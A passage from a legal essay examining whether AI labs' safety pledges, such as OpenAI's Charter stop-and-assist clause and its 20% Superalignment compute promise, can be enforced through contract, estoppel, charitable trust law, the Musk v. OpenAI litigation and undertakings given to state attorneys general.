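Dartmouth argued that the 1891 text was a board resolution, which a later board could change. A law professor had made a similar case in Dartmouth Independent's *The 1891 Trustee Resolution was not a contract* (2007), describing the resolution as a political response to the tensions of the time. The association replied that, in exchange for the seats, it had agreed to find suitable candidates, drop a threatened lawsuit, stop discouraging donations and send its members an appeal for money.

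In February 2008 Vaughan refused to dismiss any of the three claims. He found enough evidence of a bargain in the decades of negotiation, and he thought the parties' conduct since 1891 was the best objective evidence of what they had intended. The terms were clear enough because both sides had evidently known how to follow them. On estoppel, the association had pleaded that it gave up its lawsuit and raised money in reliance on the trustees' promise. Vaughan rejected the trustees' argument that the 1891 board had no authority to give away its power over appointments forever, partly because both sides had acted on the arrangement for so long.

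The ruling immediately led the trustees to indefinitely postpone adding the eight seats (The Dartmouth's *Board postpones indefinitely decision to add 8 charter members* (2008)). But the case ended without a trial. In June 2008 alumni gave 60% of the vote to a new executive committee that had promised to end the suit, and the committee and the college had the court dismiss it permanently. Dartmouth College's *Superior Court Grants Dartmouth’s Request for Summary Judgment in Governance Lawsuit* (2010) describes these events and the failure of a second suit by seven individual alumni. The judge in that suit held that the first dismissal barred even their promissory estoppel claim (The Dartmouth's *Court dismisses second alumni lawsuit* (2010)), and the state's supreme court upheld the result in 2011 (Dartmouth College's *Supreme Court of N.H. Decision Affirms Dartmouth Governance Reforms* (2011)).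 No court decided whether the 1891 resolution was a contract.

A nonprofit's resolution can therefore support a contract claim that survives a motion to dismiss, provided an organized group bargained for the resolution. The alumni's claim also depended on who controlled the association. If a lab made its safety pledge to a staff association or an advocacy group, the lab's allies could win control of that group and release the lab from the pledge.

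OpenAI's past conduct would help its critics much less than Dartmouth's helped the alumni. Dartmouth seated alumni trustees year after year, but OpenAI has never carried out the stop-and-assist clause, so a court could not infer from past performance what the parties thought they had agreed.

### The 20% compute pledge

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is processing power, and the chips that provide it were scarce.

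Less than a year later, in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it never received anything close to 20% and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In the 2026 New Yorker article, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of that was on the oldest cluster of machines, "with the worst chips". According to the article, when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

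A court would have to decide what OpenAI owed and when, even though this looks like an obvious broken promise. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% or 2% in the first year and still kept the pledge.

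The percentages are also hard to compare, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute. If the company's total doubled after the pledge, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one. That is still far below 20%, but close to the 5% a year that would result from spreading the pledge evenly over four years. OpenAI could also count compute used by other teams for alignment research, because the pledge was to the effort and not only to one group.

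None of these arguments is a complete defense. A company that disbands the team in its first year and calls the target unrealistic can hardly claim that it planned to provide most of the chips in year four. A judge could probably identify a minimum that OpenAI owed under any sensible reading of the pledge, then ask whether OpenAI had ever intended to provide that much.

It is less clear who could have sued. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". This suggests that OpenAI's promise kept researchers from leaving, which is close to the reliance that promissory estoppel requires. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job in August 2023 because of the pledge would have a loss to claim. The pledge's four-year term would also distinguish the case from *Asmus*, in which the employer had set no fixed period.

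Even a researcher who sued and won would most likely have received money for the lost job, not a court order directing chips to safety research. No one could have recovered anything for the loss of the pledge's public benefit, safer AI. Researchers also had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing vested equity under OpenAI's exit terms. No one appears to have brought a claim.

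### Twelve former employees and the Charter

In April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the federal judge hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to a case) from twelve former OpenAI employees. In it, they said the Charter had influenced their careers. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Richard Ngo, and most had worked on AI safety or policy.

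Former OpenAI employees wrote in a brief that the company had used its nonprofit control to recruit people worried about safety, some of whom turned down offers from Google and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition* reports that they also described a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. They argued that OpenAI could no longer credibly make the commitment in its stop-and-assist clause under the restructuring it then planned, which would have taken control away from the nonprofit, because shareholders would want it to race a leading rival.

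One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a personal declaration. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes his conclusion that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which may be a reason to discount his view, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

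These facts are useful for an estoppel claim. Turning down a job at Google is a clear detriment, and a company that uses a text in recruiting expects recruits to rely on it. But the employees' account is more about who controlled OpenAI than about any specific promise in the Charter. To sue over the clause, an employee would also have to show that OpenAI broke it. A restructuring that makes a promise harder to keep is not yet a breach, unless the company makes clear that it will not perform. Markov's declaration could also weaken a claim, because an employee who had concluded that the Charter was a smoke screen could not reasonably rely on it after that.

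Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the former OpenAI employees' amicus brief in a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, objecting that it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the footnote. In the same ruling, she rejected Musk's express contract claim but let an implied contract claim continue (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025)).

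At that stage, the judge had to decide only whether Musk's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Evidence from twelve more people could not help her with that, and she did not decide whether the employees were right. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that outsiders normally file amicus briefs to offer a legal perspective, and that Musk could have had the employees give evidence directly. The employees had no claims of their own before the court. If one of them had sued OpenAI over a job taken because of the Charter, the same facts would have been central to the case.

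### How far a board can promise away its judgment

Even if a claimant proves that a lab made a definite, binding promise, the lab could still argue that its board had no power to make it. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board manages the corporation unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Courts have inferred from this that directors cannot contract away their judgment on central matters.

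The classic case is *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Holders of a majority of an oil company's shares had agreed to act as a bloc, and had also agreed on how the directors they chose would vote on the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to enforce the part about directors' votes, saying it would not approve agreements under which directors lose "in a very substantial way their duty to use their own best judgment". The Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal in 1957 on a different ground, but judges still use the phrase as a test.

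News Corp. relied on the same principle to defend its poison pill. Chandler answered that every contract limits a board, and that section 141(a) only prevents directors from ceding their power to outsiders. News Corp. had given power to its shareholders, whom he regarded as the ultimate source of the board's authority. He distinguished three Delaware Supreme Court decisions against boards because the directors in each case had taken power away from shareholders. Delaware Litigation's *Shareholder v. Director Powers* (2006) reports that law professors Gordon Smith and Stephen Bainbridge thought he was wrong to let shareholders restrict the board by agreement.

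The Court of Chancery applied section 141(a) more strictly in February 2024. The investment bank Moelis & Company had signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most of its important decisions. A pension fund that owned stock challenged the agreement, and the court held that it violated section 141(a) on its face (DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026)). The judge distinguished ordinary commercial contracts, which may restrict a company heavily, from internal governance arrangements, to which he applied the *Abercrombie* test. The company could have given its founder much the same powers in its certificate of incorporation.

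Delaware's legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It lets a corporation contract with its current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions or to require someone's approval for them. The contract can include only terms that the certificate of incorporation could lawfully contain.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the agreement. It did not decide whether the founder's rights were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026), so it neither approved nor rejected the Chancery court's reading of section 141(a). Lateness is no defense if an act is "void", meaning that it never had legal effect, but it can be if the act is only "voidable", meaning that a court may set it aside. According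 to O'Connell and Lagoumis's *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (2026), an act is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing.

Section 141(a) governs Delaware nonprofits unless their certificates provide otherwise, so the *Abercrombie* principle applies to the OpenAI Foundation. Its rationale may even be stronger there, since the directors exercise their judgment for the public and no shareholders can overrule them. But Chandler's answer is hard to extend to the Foundation, because it has no owners to whom its board could return power, and a rival lab or an employee is an outsider.

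Section 122(18) is of little use to the Foundation. For a nonprofit without stock, Delaware's statute generally treats "stockholders" as "members". OpenAI's original certificate provided for no members, while its first bylaws made the directors the members. Under either document, the Foundation could at most use the section to contract with its own directors. The *Moelis* appeal might help someone enforce an old pledge. A lab can lawfully put a safety pledge in its certificate, so a contract containing one would probably be only voidable, and a challenge to it might fail if brought too late. But courts are reluctant to hold delay against the state, so an attorney general might still be able to challenge the contract.

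### A binding stop-and-assist clause

The Foundation could try to make the clause enforceable by signing a contract with an independent safety institute. An expert panel would decide when a qualifying rival was close to AGI. The Foundation would then have to make OpenAI Group stop competing with the rival and start assisting it, by replacing OpenAI Group's directors if necessary. If the Foundation refused, the institute could sue. Contracting with an institute instead of the rival would reduce the antitrust risk at the outset, though the eventual help might still require an agreement between competitors.

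Without an exception for fiduciary duty, this contract would be vulnerable. Suppose the panel finds that the conditions are met, but the directors conclude after careful study that the rival has become reckless. The contract would require them to help it anyway. The Foundation's board would have given outsiders one of the most central decisions it could face. In *Quickturn* (1998), one of the cases that Chandler distinguished, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a term that barred newly elected directors for six months from removing a poison pill. The Foundation's contract might bind directors who joined decades after it was signed.

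The institute could reasonably reply that the board used its judgment when it signed, as boards do whenever they make a long-term contract. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that helping others to achieve safe AGI would fulfill its mission, so the contract would commit the Foundation to one way of pursuing its purpose. Vaughan accepted a comparable argument in the Dartmouth case, where the trustees had indefinitely shared their power of appointment. But he was applying New Hampshire law to an arrangement that had worked for over a century. A Delaware judge would more likely refuse to force the directors to act against their considered view of the mission.

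An exception for fiduciary duty would remove most of that danger, but how much of the promise remained would depend on the wording. If the board could withdraw whenever it thought competing would better serve the mission, it would have promised almost nothing. A narrower exception could apply only when assisting the rival would breach the directors' duties, and require them to explain why in writing. Directors who believe that competing is somewhat better for humanity do not breach their duty by keeping a reasonable promise not to compete. They might well breach it by keeping the promise if they believe that the rival is reckless or that the help would be illegal. The narrower exception would leave the clause binding in the ordinary case where OpenAI simply preferred to win.

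The Foundation could also bind the business without restricting its own board's judgment. It is a stockholder of OpenAI Group, so under section 122(18) the Group could promise the Foundation that it would stop competing once the conditions were met. The Foundation's power to replace the Group's directors already lets it demand this, but a contract would add a right to sue and could be drafted to remain binding if the Foundation lost control. However, most of the Foundation directors who would decide whether to sue also sit on the Group's board.

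## Statements to donors and the charitable trust claim

Donors have a legal basis for suing that employees, rivals and the general public lack, because they give the lab property. A gift for a stated purpose can create a charitable trust, even though the donor gets nothing in return. The charity's own request for money can supply that purpose. Elon Musk relied on this idea when he sued OpenAI over what its founders had told him in its early years. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and it did not decide whether his donations had created a trust.

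### Why an appeal for money differs from a web page

A charitable trust needs someone who shows an intention to create it, specific property, and a charitable purpose. A pledge on a website supplies at most the purpose. If a lab promises online to help a rival, for example, the promise doesn't cover any particular money or computers that the lab could hold in trust.

A lab's public commitment can have much more legal force if it is repeated in a fundraising letter, because the letter can help create a charitable trust even if neither side mentions one. The donor's money is the trust property, and by giving it in response to the letter, the donor shows an intention that the lab should use it as the letter described.

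California's *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8* creates a fiduciary relationship between a charity and anyone it asks for a donation. When the charity accepts contributions, a charitable trust arises, and the charity must use them for "the declared charitable purposes for which they are sought". Anyone who solicits contributions on the charity's behalf owes the same duty.

The wording limits the duty to purposes that the charity declared and for which it sought the money, so neither a donor's private hopes nor a statement published after the gift counts. The duty covers only the contributions themselves, so a donor of $1 million gains no say over the lab's other funds. A pledge printed beside a "donate" button would probably qualify, but the OpenAI Charter's web page doesn't ask for money.

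Section 17510.8 ends by describing itself as "declarative of existing trust law principles", but read literally, it makes a trust of every donation that a charity accepts. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust. The two are probably best reconciled by looking at the purposes declared in the appeal for donations. A general appeal declares only the charity's general purposes, so the resulting duty adds little to the certificate of incorporation, whereas a specific appeal adds a real restriction on how the charity can use the money.

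### The uniform act on institutional funds

The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, or UPMIFA, also gives legal weight to a charity's fundraising appeals. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a version of it, including California and Delaware. A charity must follow the donor's intent as expressed in a "gift instrument", which the act defines to include the charity's own solicitation. The instrument must be a record, such as a letter, an email or a web page. According to the drafters' commentary, a document counts only if the donor and the charity both knew or should have known its terms when the donor made the gift. A brochure the lab mailed to the donor would meet that test, but a policy the donor never saw probably wouldn't.

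To lift such a restriction, the board needs the donor's written consent or, except for small, old funds, a court's approval after notice to the attorney general.

UPMIFA covers a charity's funds, not all its property. The main exclusion is "program-related assets", which a charity holds primarily to do its work rather than as an investment. A lab's chips, offices and models would normally qualify. The OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group are harder to classify because they give the Foundation control of the business that pursues its mission but are also by far its largest source of wealth. The act also excludes money that an outside trustee, such as a bank, holds for the charity, and funds in which a private person has an interest.

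### Delaware and California

Delaware has no close counterpart to section 17510.8. A donor there would rely on UPMIFA or prove under general trust law that the gift came with enforceable terms. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation by the rules for corporations, not the stricter rules for trustees, because the founder had chosen to incorporate it. Delaware courts have traditionally left enforcement of charitable gifts to the attorney general.

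California lets some donors sue to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the law in Musk's case, in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in a trust to sue as well. In a 2005 case, an appeals court allowed a donor to sue the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery on condition that it support basic science research, but the university failed to hire a qualified person.

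OpenAI argued that Delaware law should apply because it had incorporated there. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because California had the closer connection. OpenAI had its main office in California, had built up its charitable assets there and had allegedly broken its duties there. Other judges don't have to follow her, but if they do, a lab cannot avoid California's donor-friendly rules by incorporating in Delaware.

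### A $1 million gift

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a California lab that has pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. The lab has $1 billion in other assets, and the purpose in its certificate is as broad as OpenAI's.

| How the pledge and the gift were connected | What the pledge binds |
|---|---|
| The lab's appeal stated that donations would pay for assisting such a rival | The gift |
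| The appeal quoted the pledge but did not say how the lab would use donations | Possibly the gift |
| The donor's covering letter limited the gift to assisting such a rival, and the lab kept the money | The gift |
| The donor read the pledge on the lab's website and gave without comment | Probably nothing |
| The lab published the pledge after receiving the gift | Nothing |
| The appeal promised only that the lab would "put safety first" | Nothing beyond the lab's existing purpose |
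| The certificate already included the pledge in the lab's purpose | All the lab's assets, whether or not the donor read it |

The second case is the hardest because a promise to stop competing concerns the lab's behavior, not the use of particular money. A court might forbid the lab to spend the $1 million on competing with the rival, but the lab could then spend the gift on other work and compete with its other $1 billion. Donors who want to change a lab's behavior, not just its use of their money, would do better with a contract.

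The vague promise creates no separate restriction on the donor's gift because almost any spending could satisfy it. A judge could still use its wording to help interpret the lab's existing purpose, under the ordinary rules on outside evidence.

Even a donor who wins may not get a refund. California courts prefer to treat a restricted gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift that the charity forfeits if it breaks the condition, so the usual remedy is an order to use the money for its restricted purpose. If the lab has already spent the money, a court may be able to trace it to what the lab bought, which is relatively easy with a building and very hard with research.

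### From a "founding agreement" to a charitable trust

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco in February 2024. His complaint centered on an alleged "Founding Agreement" in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman promised to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit and to share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. No single signed document contained this agreement. Musk pieced it together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI denied that it existed. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, before a judge ruled on it (Fortune, 2025).

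On August 5, 2024, Musk sued again, this time in federal court. By November he had expanded the case to twenty-six claims and added Microsoft as a defendant. Judge Gonzalez Rogers postponed most of the claims, including the antitrust ones, to a later phase. The claims closest to OpenAI's promises had the following outcomes.

| Claim | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Emails from 2015 to 2019 | Dismissed, May 2025 |
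| Implied contract | The parties' conduct | Allowed to proceed, May 2025; Musk dropped it for unjust enrichment that October |
| False advertising | OpenAI's public statements | Dismissed, May 2025 |
| Self-dealing and breach of fiduciary duty, on OpenAI's behalf | The founders' dealings with the for-profit business | Dismissed, March and May 2025 |
| Fraud | Assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit | Allowed to go to trial, January 2026; Musk dropped it that April |
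| Breach of charitable trust | Terms attached to Musk's donations | Allowed to go to trial, January 2026; too late, May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | Benefits OpenAI kept from the donations | Allowed to go to trial, January 2026; too late, May 2026 |

The "Founding Agreement" therefore failed as an express contract. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers noted that both sides agreed no single document was a contract, and she rejected the argument that years of emails together formed one. But she accepted that Musk had described conduct from which a jury might infer an agreement.

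The claims on OpenAI's behalf failed because Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, were no longer members of the nonprofit and so could not sue in its name. As a result, the court never considered whether the directors had breached their fiduciary duty to OpenAI.

### The attorney general's refusal

Musk could have avoided the membership problem if California's attorney general had let him sue as a relator, but the office refused in April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter, in which supervising deputy Caitlin Noble concluded that the request did not serve the public interest. She wrote that Musk seemed to want "the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months earlier, he and a group of investors had offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's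 assets.

Musk asked the office to reconsider. In June 2025 Noble replied that Musk had no legal right to reconsideration, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

The refusal was about whether Musk was suitable to represent the public. It did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a trust, and the attorney general continued to review the company's restructuring. But the refusal left Musk with only the claims he could bring as a donor, which depended on what he had given and on what terms.

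### What Musk gave

Press reports put Musk's donations at between $38 million and $45 million, and the court's own figures also differ. Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) refers to "$44+ million". Her January 2026 order, written on a much fuller record, gives approximately $38 million. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. He paid just under $10 million of that rent after he left the board in February 2018.

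Musk paid most of this through intermediaries. Some went through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its tax exemption. Later payments came from donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately, gives up ownership of the money, and then advises the fund on which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that by giving this way, Musk had lost any legal interest in the donations. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She worried that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

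### The evidence of a specific purpose

In late 2024 Musk asked the court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company before the trial. He offered emails as evidence that his donations had conditions. In June 2015 Altman had emailed him a plan for a nonprofit lab whose technology would be used "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied, "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that no single company or person controlled AI.

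The clearest exchange came in September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure. Musk told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding the lab until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk also submitted his own posts on X from 2023 and 2024, in which he accused OpenAI of betrayal. He wrote them years after his last donation, so they are weak evidence of its terms.

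Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had sought the donations on these terms. But there was no gift agreement, and Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In March 2025 she called the outcome a "toss-up" and refused the injunction. She added that if a trust existed, protecting it would be in the public interest. She based this on the certificate of incorporation, which stated that OpenAI was not "organized for the private gain of any person".

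Musk had less success with a statement on OpenAI's website. On December 11, 2015, OpenAI announced there that it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and Musk cited this in his false advertising claim. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because Musk, by his own account, had agreed to fund the lab in June 2015, six months before the announcement. He had also helped write the announcement. Her ruling concerned advertising law, but a trust claim based on the same page would have a similar problem, since a donor cannot have given in response to something the charity had not yet published.

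The Charter's stop-and-assist clause would have helped Musk even less. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, after he had left the board and made most of his donations. Only his later rent payments could have been a response to it, and nothing in the court's orders suggests that OpenAI used the Charter to solicit them. Musk claimed that the terms of his donations were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and open-source its technology.

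OpenAI's main defense was that Musk had made a general gift to a charity whose purposes he liked. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept this without a trial. She reasoned that a donor's purpose can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, even though the hospital already does such research. A jury could therefore find that Musk had given money on condition that the lab remain nonprofit and open-source.

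OpenAI's reply has some force. If agreeing with a charity's existing character is enough, almost any large founding donor could claim a veto over later changes. Musk's testimony didn't help him here, because he described relying on things that every donor to OpenAI could have relied on. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having no contract, told the court "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," and said he had relied on the founding mission and a review of the "corporate charter", meaning the certificate.

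The September 2017 exchange was probably Musk's best evidence, because he explicitly linked future money to the nonprofit structure. But it could support a trust only over what he gave afterwards, which was chiefly the rent. Any trust over the earlier $5 million payments depended on the much looser exchanges of 2015 and 2016.

In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew that it wanted to "build a closed, for profit thing". However, OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption did not disclose any agreement with Musk.

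Brockman's private notes attracted more attention than any of this. After meeting Musk in November 2017, he wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes mattered most to the fraud claims, which depended on what Brockman intended. They were less relevant to whether Musk's money came with conditions, which depended more on what the two sides had said to each other. Musk dropped the fraud claims on the eve of trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

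### What the jury had to decide

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and the jury heard eleven days of testimony. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its verdict. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* describes her seventeen pages of instructions. She told the jurors that a donation for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but one for specific purposes can. She gave the example of a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease".

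That example seems narrower than the one in her January order, in which a gift for medical research in general was enough. The difference could have mattered a lot, because Musk described his purpose at trial roughly as "safe, open-source AI for the benefit of humanity", which is closer in breadth to medical research than to research on one disease.

The parties also disagreed about whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" donations from Musk after the founding, and they filed briefs on the question on April 30, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that the requests fell "squarely within the scope of the statute", which is almost certainly section 17510.8. Whether a charity can solicit its own co-chair is debatable. Musk helped to design OpenAI and write its public announcements, so he seemed more like one of the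 people making the appeal than a member of the public responding to it.

In closing arguments, an OpenAI lawyer told the jury that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's donations (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Musk's side argued that OpenAI broke the trust with its 2023 deal, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and received more rights to the technology.

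The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. Each claim had a cutoff date, and the claim failed if Musk knew or should have known before then that he had it.

| Claim | Defendant | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
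| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Three years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

The defendants could point to several early warnings. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

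Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him everything. In a March 2019 message, Altman described a company whose investors "should never expect a profit". He did not mention that their profits were capped at a very high level, or that OpenAI would move nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the company. Musk said the breach became clear to him only with the 2023 Microsoft deal.

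### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both claims against OpenAI. The claim against Microsoft also failed. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and said there was so much evidence for the finding that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form. They did not decide whether the emails had created a charitable trust, whether Musk's purpose was specific enough, or whether the Microsoft deal breached the trust. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI had not breached Musk's charitable trust, but the jury made no such finding. For the charitable trust claim, the law on statements to donors has not changed since January 2026, when a judge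 thought the evidence strong enough for a trial.

The verdict also left open what Musk could have won, because it ended a second phase on remedies that was already under way. He had asked for $134 billion, about 3,500 times the amount he donated. To get close to that, he would have needed to show that the whole business grew out of property held in trust, not just that OpenAI had misused $38 million. A donor with a smaller gift and clearer terms would have an easier case but much less to gain.

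Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California (The Decoder (2026)). Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal immediately, without waiting for the claims that the judge had set aside. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal, because when he should have known about his claim is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, not to a decision that the trust existed.

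### Time limits and old pledges

A pledge can still be enforceable years after it was made, because the time limit for suing generally starts when the claimant knows, or should know, that the lab has broken the pledge. If a donor gave money in 2018 for a specific purpose and the lab first misused it in 2030, the donor could still sue in 2032.

Gradual change is much riskier for a claimant. Musk tolerated the first two Microsoft investments and objected to the third, as a patient donor might well do. The jury evidently thought he should have acted sooner. The verdict form doesn't record which event should have alerted him, so later donors can't tell whether a draft term sheet is enough to start the limitations period or whether it takes a public announcement. It is safest to assume that the period starts at the first clear warning.

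A lab can therefore protect itself in court by announcing that it is abandoning a pledge, because everyone who relied on the pledge then has a limited time to object. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026, which omit the stop-and-assist clause, might count as such an announcement. But OpenAI left the Charter online, and it cannot easily tell donors both that the clause still applies and that they should have known it had been dropped.

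The clause would make it especially hard to decide when to sue, because there is no agreed test for when OpenAI has broken it. A donor who sues too early has no breach to complain of, but one who waits for certainty may be told that the signs were obvious years earlier and the time limit has passed. A donor with this much at stake could ask the lab to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while the two sides talk.

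The time limit for suing also depends on the type of claim. California allows four years for a written contract but two for an oral one. The researchers who stayed at OpenAI because it promised computing power for safety work learned by May 2024 that it had disbanded their team. If their claim rested on spoken assurances, it had probably expired by May 2026.

Under California's Government Code, the state's attorney general has far longer to sue to enforce a charitable trust, up to ten years after the claim arises. Musk's defeat does not bind the attorney general, because Musk was suing only for himself. For the transfers that followed the creation of OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, the ten-year period would last until at least 2029.

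## Undertakings given to attorneys general

California's attorney general can sue over a charitable trust, and he can also try to hold OpenAI to what it promised his office. In October 2025, OpenAI gave him and Delaware's attorney general each a set of written commitments before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring. One of these commitments concerns the OpenAI Charter.

### What changes when the promise is to the state

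The California Attorney General's memorandum of October 27, 2025 is an agreement between the OpenAI Foundation and the attorney general, who acts for the people of California. Under the words "It is therefore agreed", OpenAI made a series of "representations" about how it would run the restructured business. In return, the attorney general promised not to object to the restructuring. By contrast, OpenAI addressed its Charter to nobody in particular and asked for nothing in return, which is the main reason the Charter probably isn't a contract.

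OpenAI can edit its website at any time, but the memorandum has no expiry date and, under paragraph 27, ends only if both sides consent in writing. A future attorney general could release OpenAI from it, and the memorandum does not require a hearing or a public announcement first.

Private claimants can sue only for their own losses, whereas the attorney general represents everyone who loses if AI becomes less safe.

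One weakness is that OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, is not a party. An OpenAI lawyer signed for the nonprofit Foundation alone, and the Group filed its certificate of incorporation a day later. Yet many of the commitments, including the one about the Charter, describe what the Group will do. If the Group broke one, the state would probably have to sue the Foundation and ask the court to make the Foundation use its power over the Group's directors. That seems feasible because the Foundation appoints all of them.

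### Mission, duties and safety decisions

In paragraph 3, OpenAI agreed that the Group's mission would be identical to the Foundation's. It also agreed that the Foundation's mission, "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation", would remain its mission "as of the Recapitalization". Because "as of" refers to a single date, OpenAI did not promise to keep the mission unchanged after that. The Foundation would still need a court's approval to apply a changed mission to assets it already held.

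Under paragraph 5, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public, and they must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". Paragraph 3 ties the mission to the certificate, so this undertaking covers the purpose stated there but not the Charter. Delaware law defines the duties, and a California judge would have to apply it. The directors already owed most of these duties, but California can now enforce them as a promise.

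OpenAI's commitments on safety, in paragraphs 8 to 11, are much more specific:

- **Paragraph 8:** The Group's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.
- **Paragraph 9:** The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the Group must give it an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.
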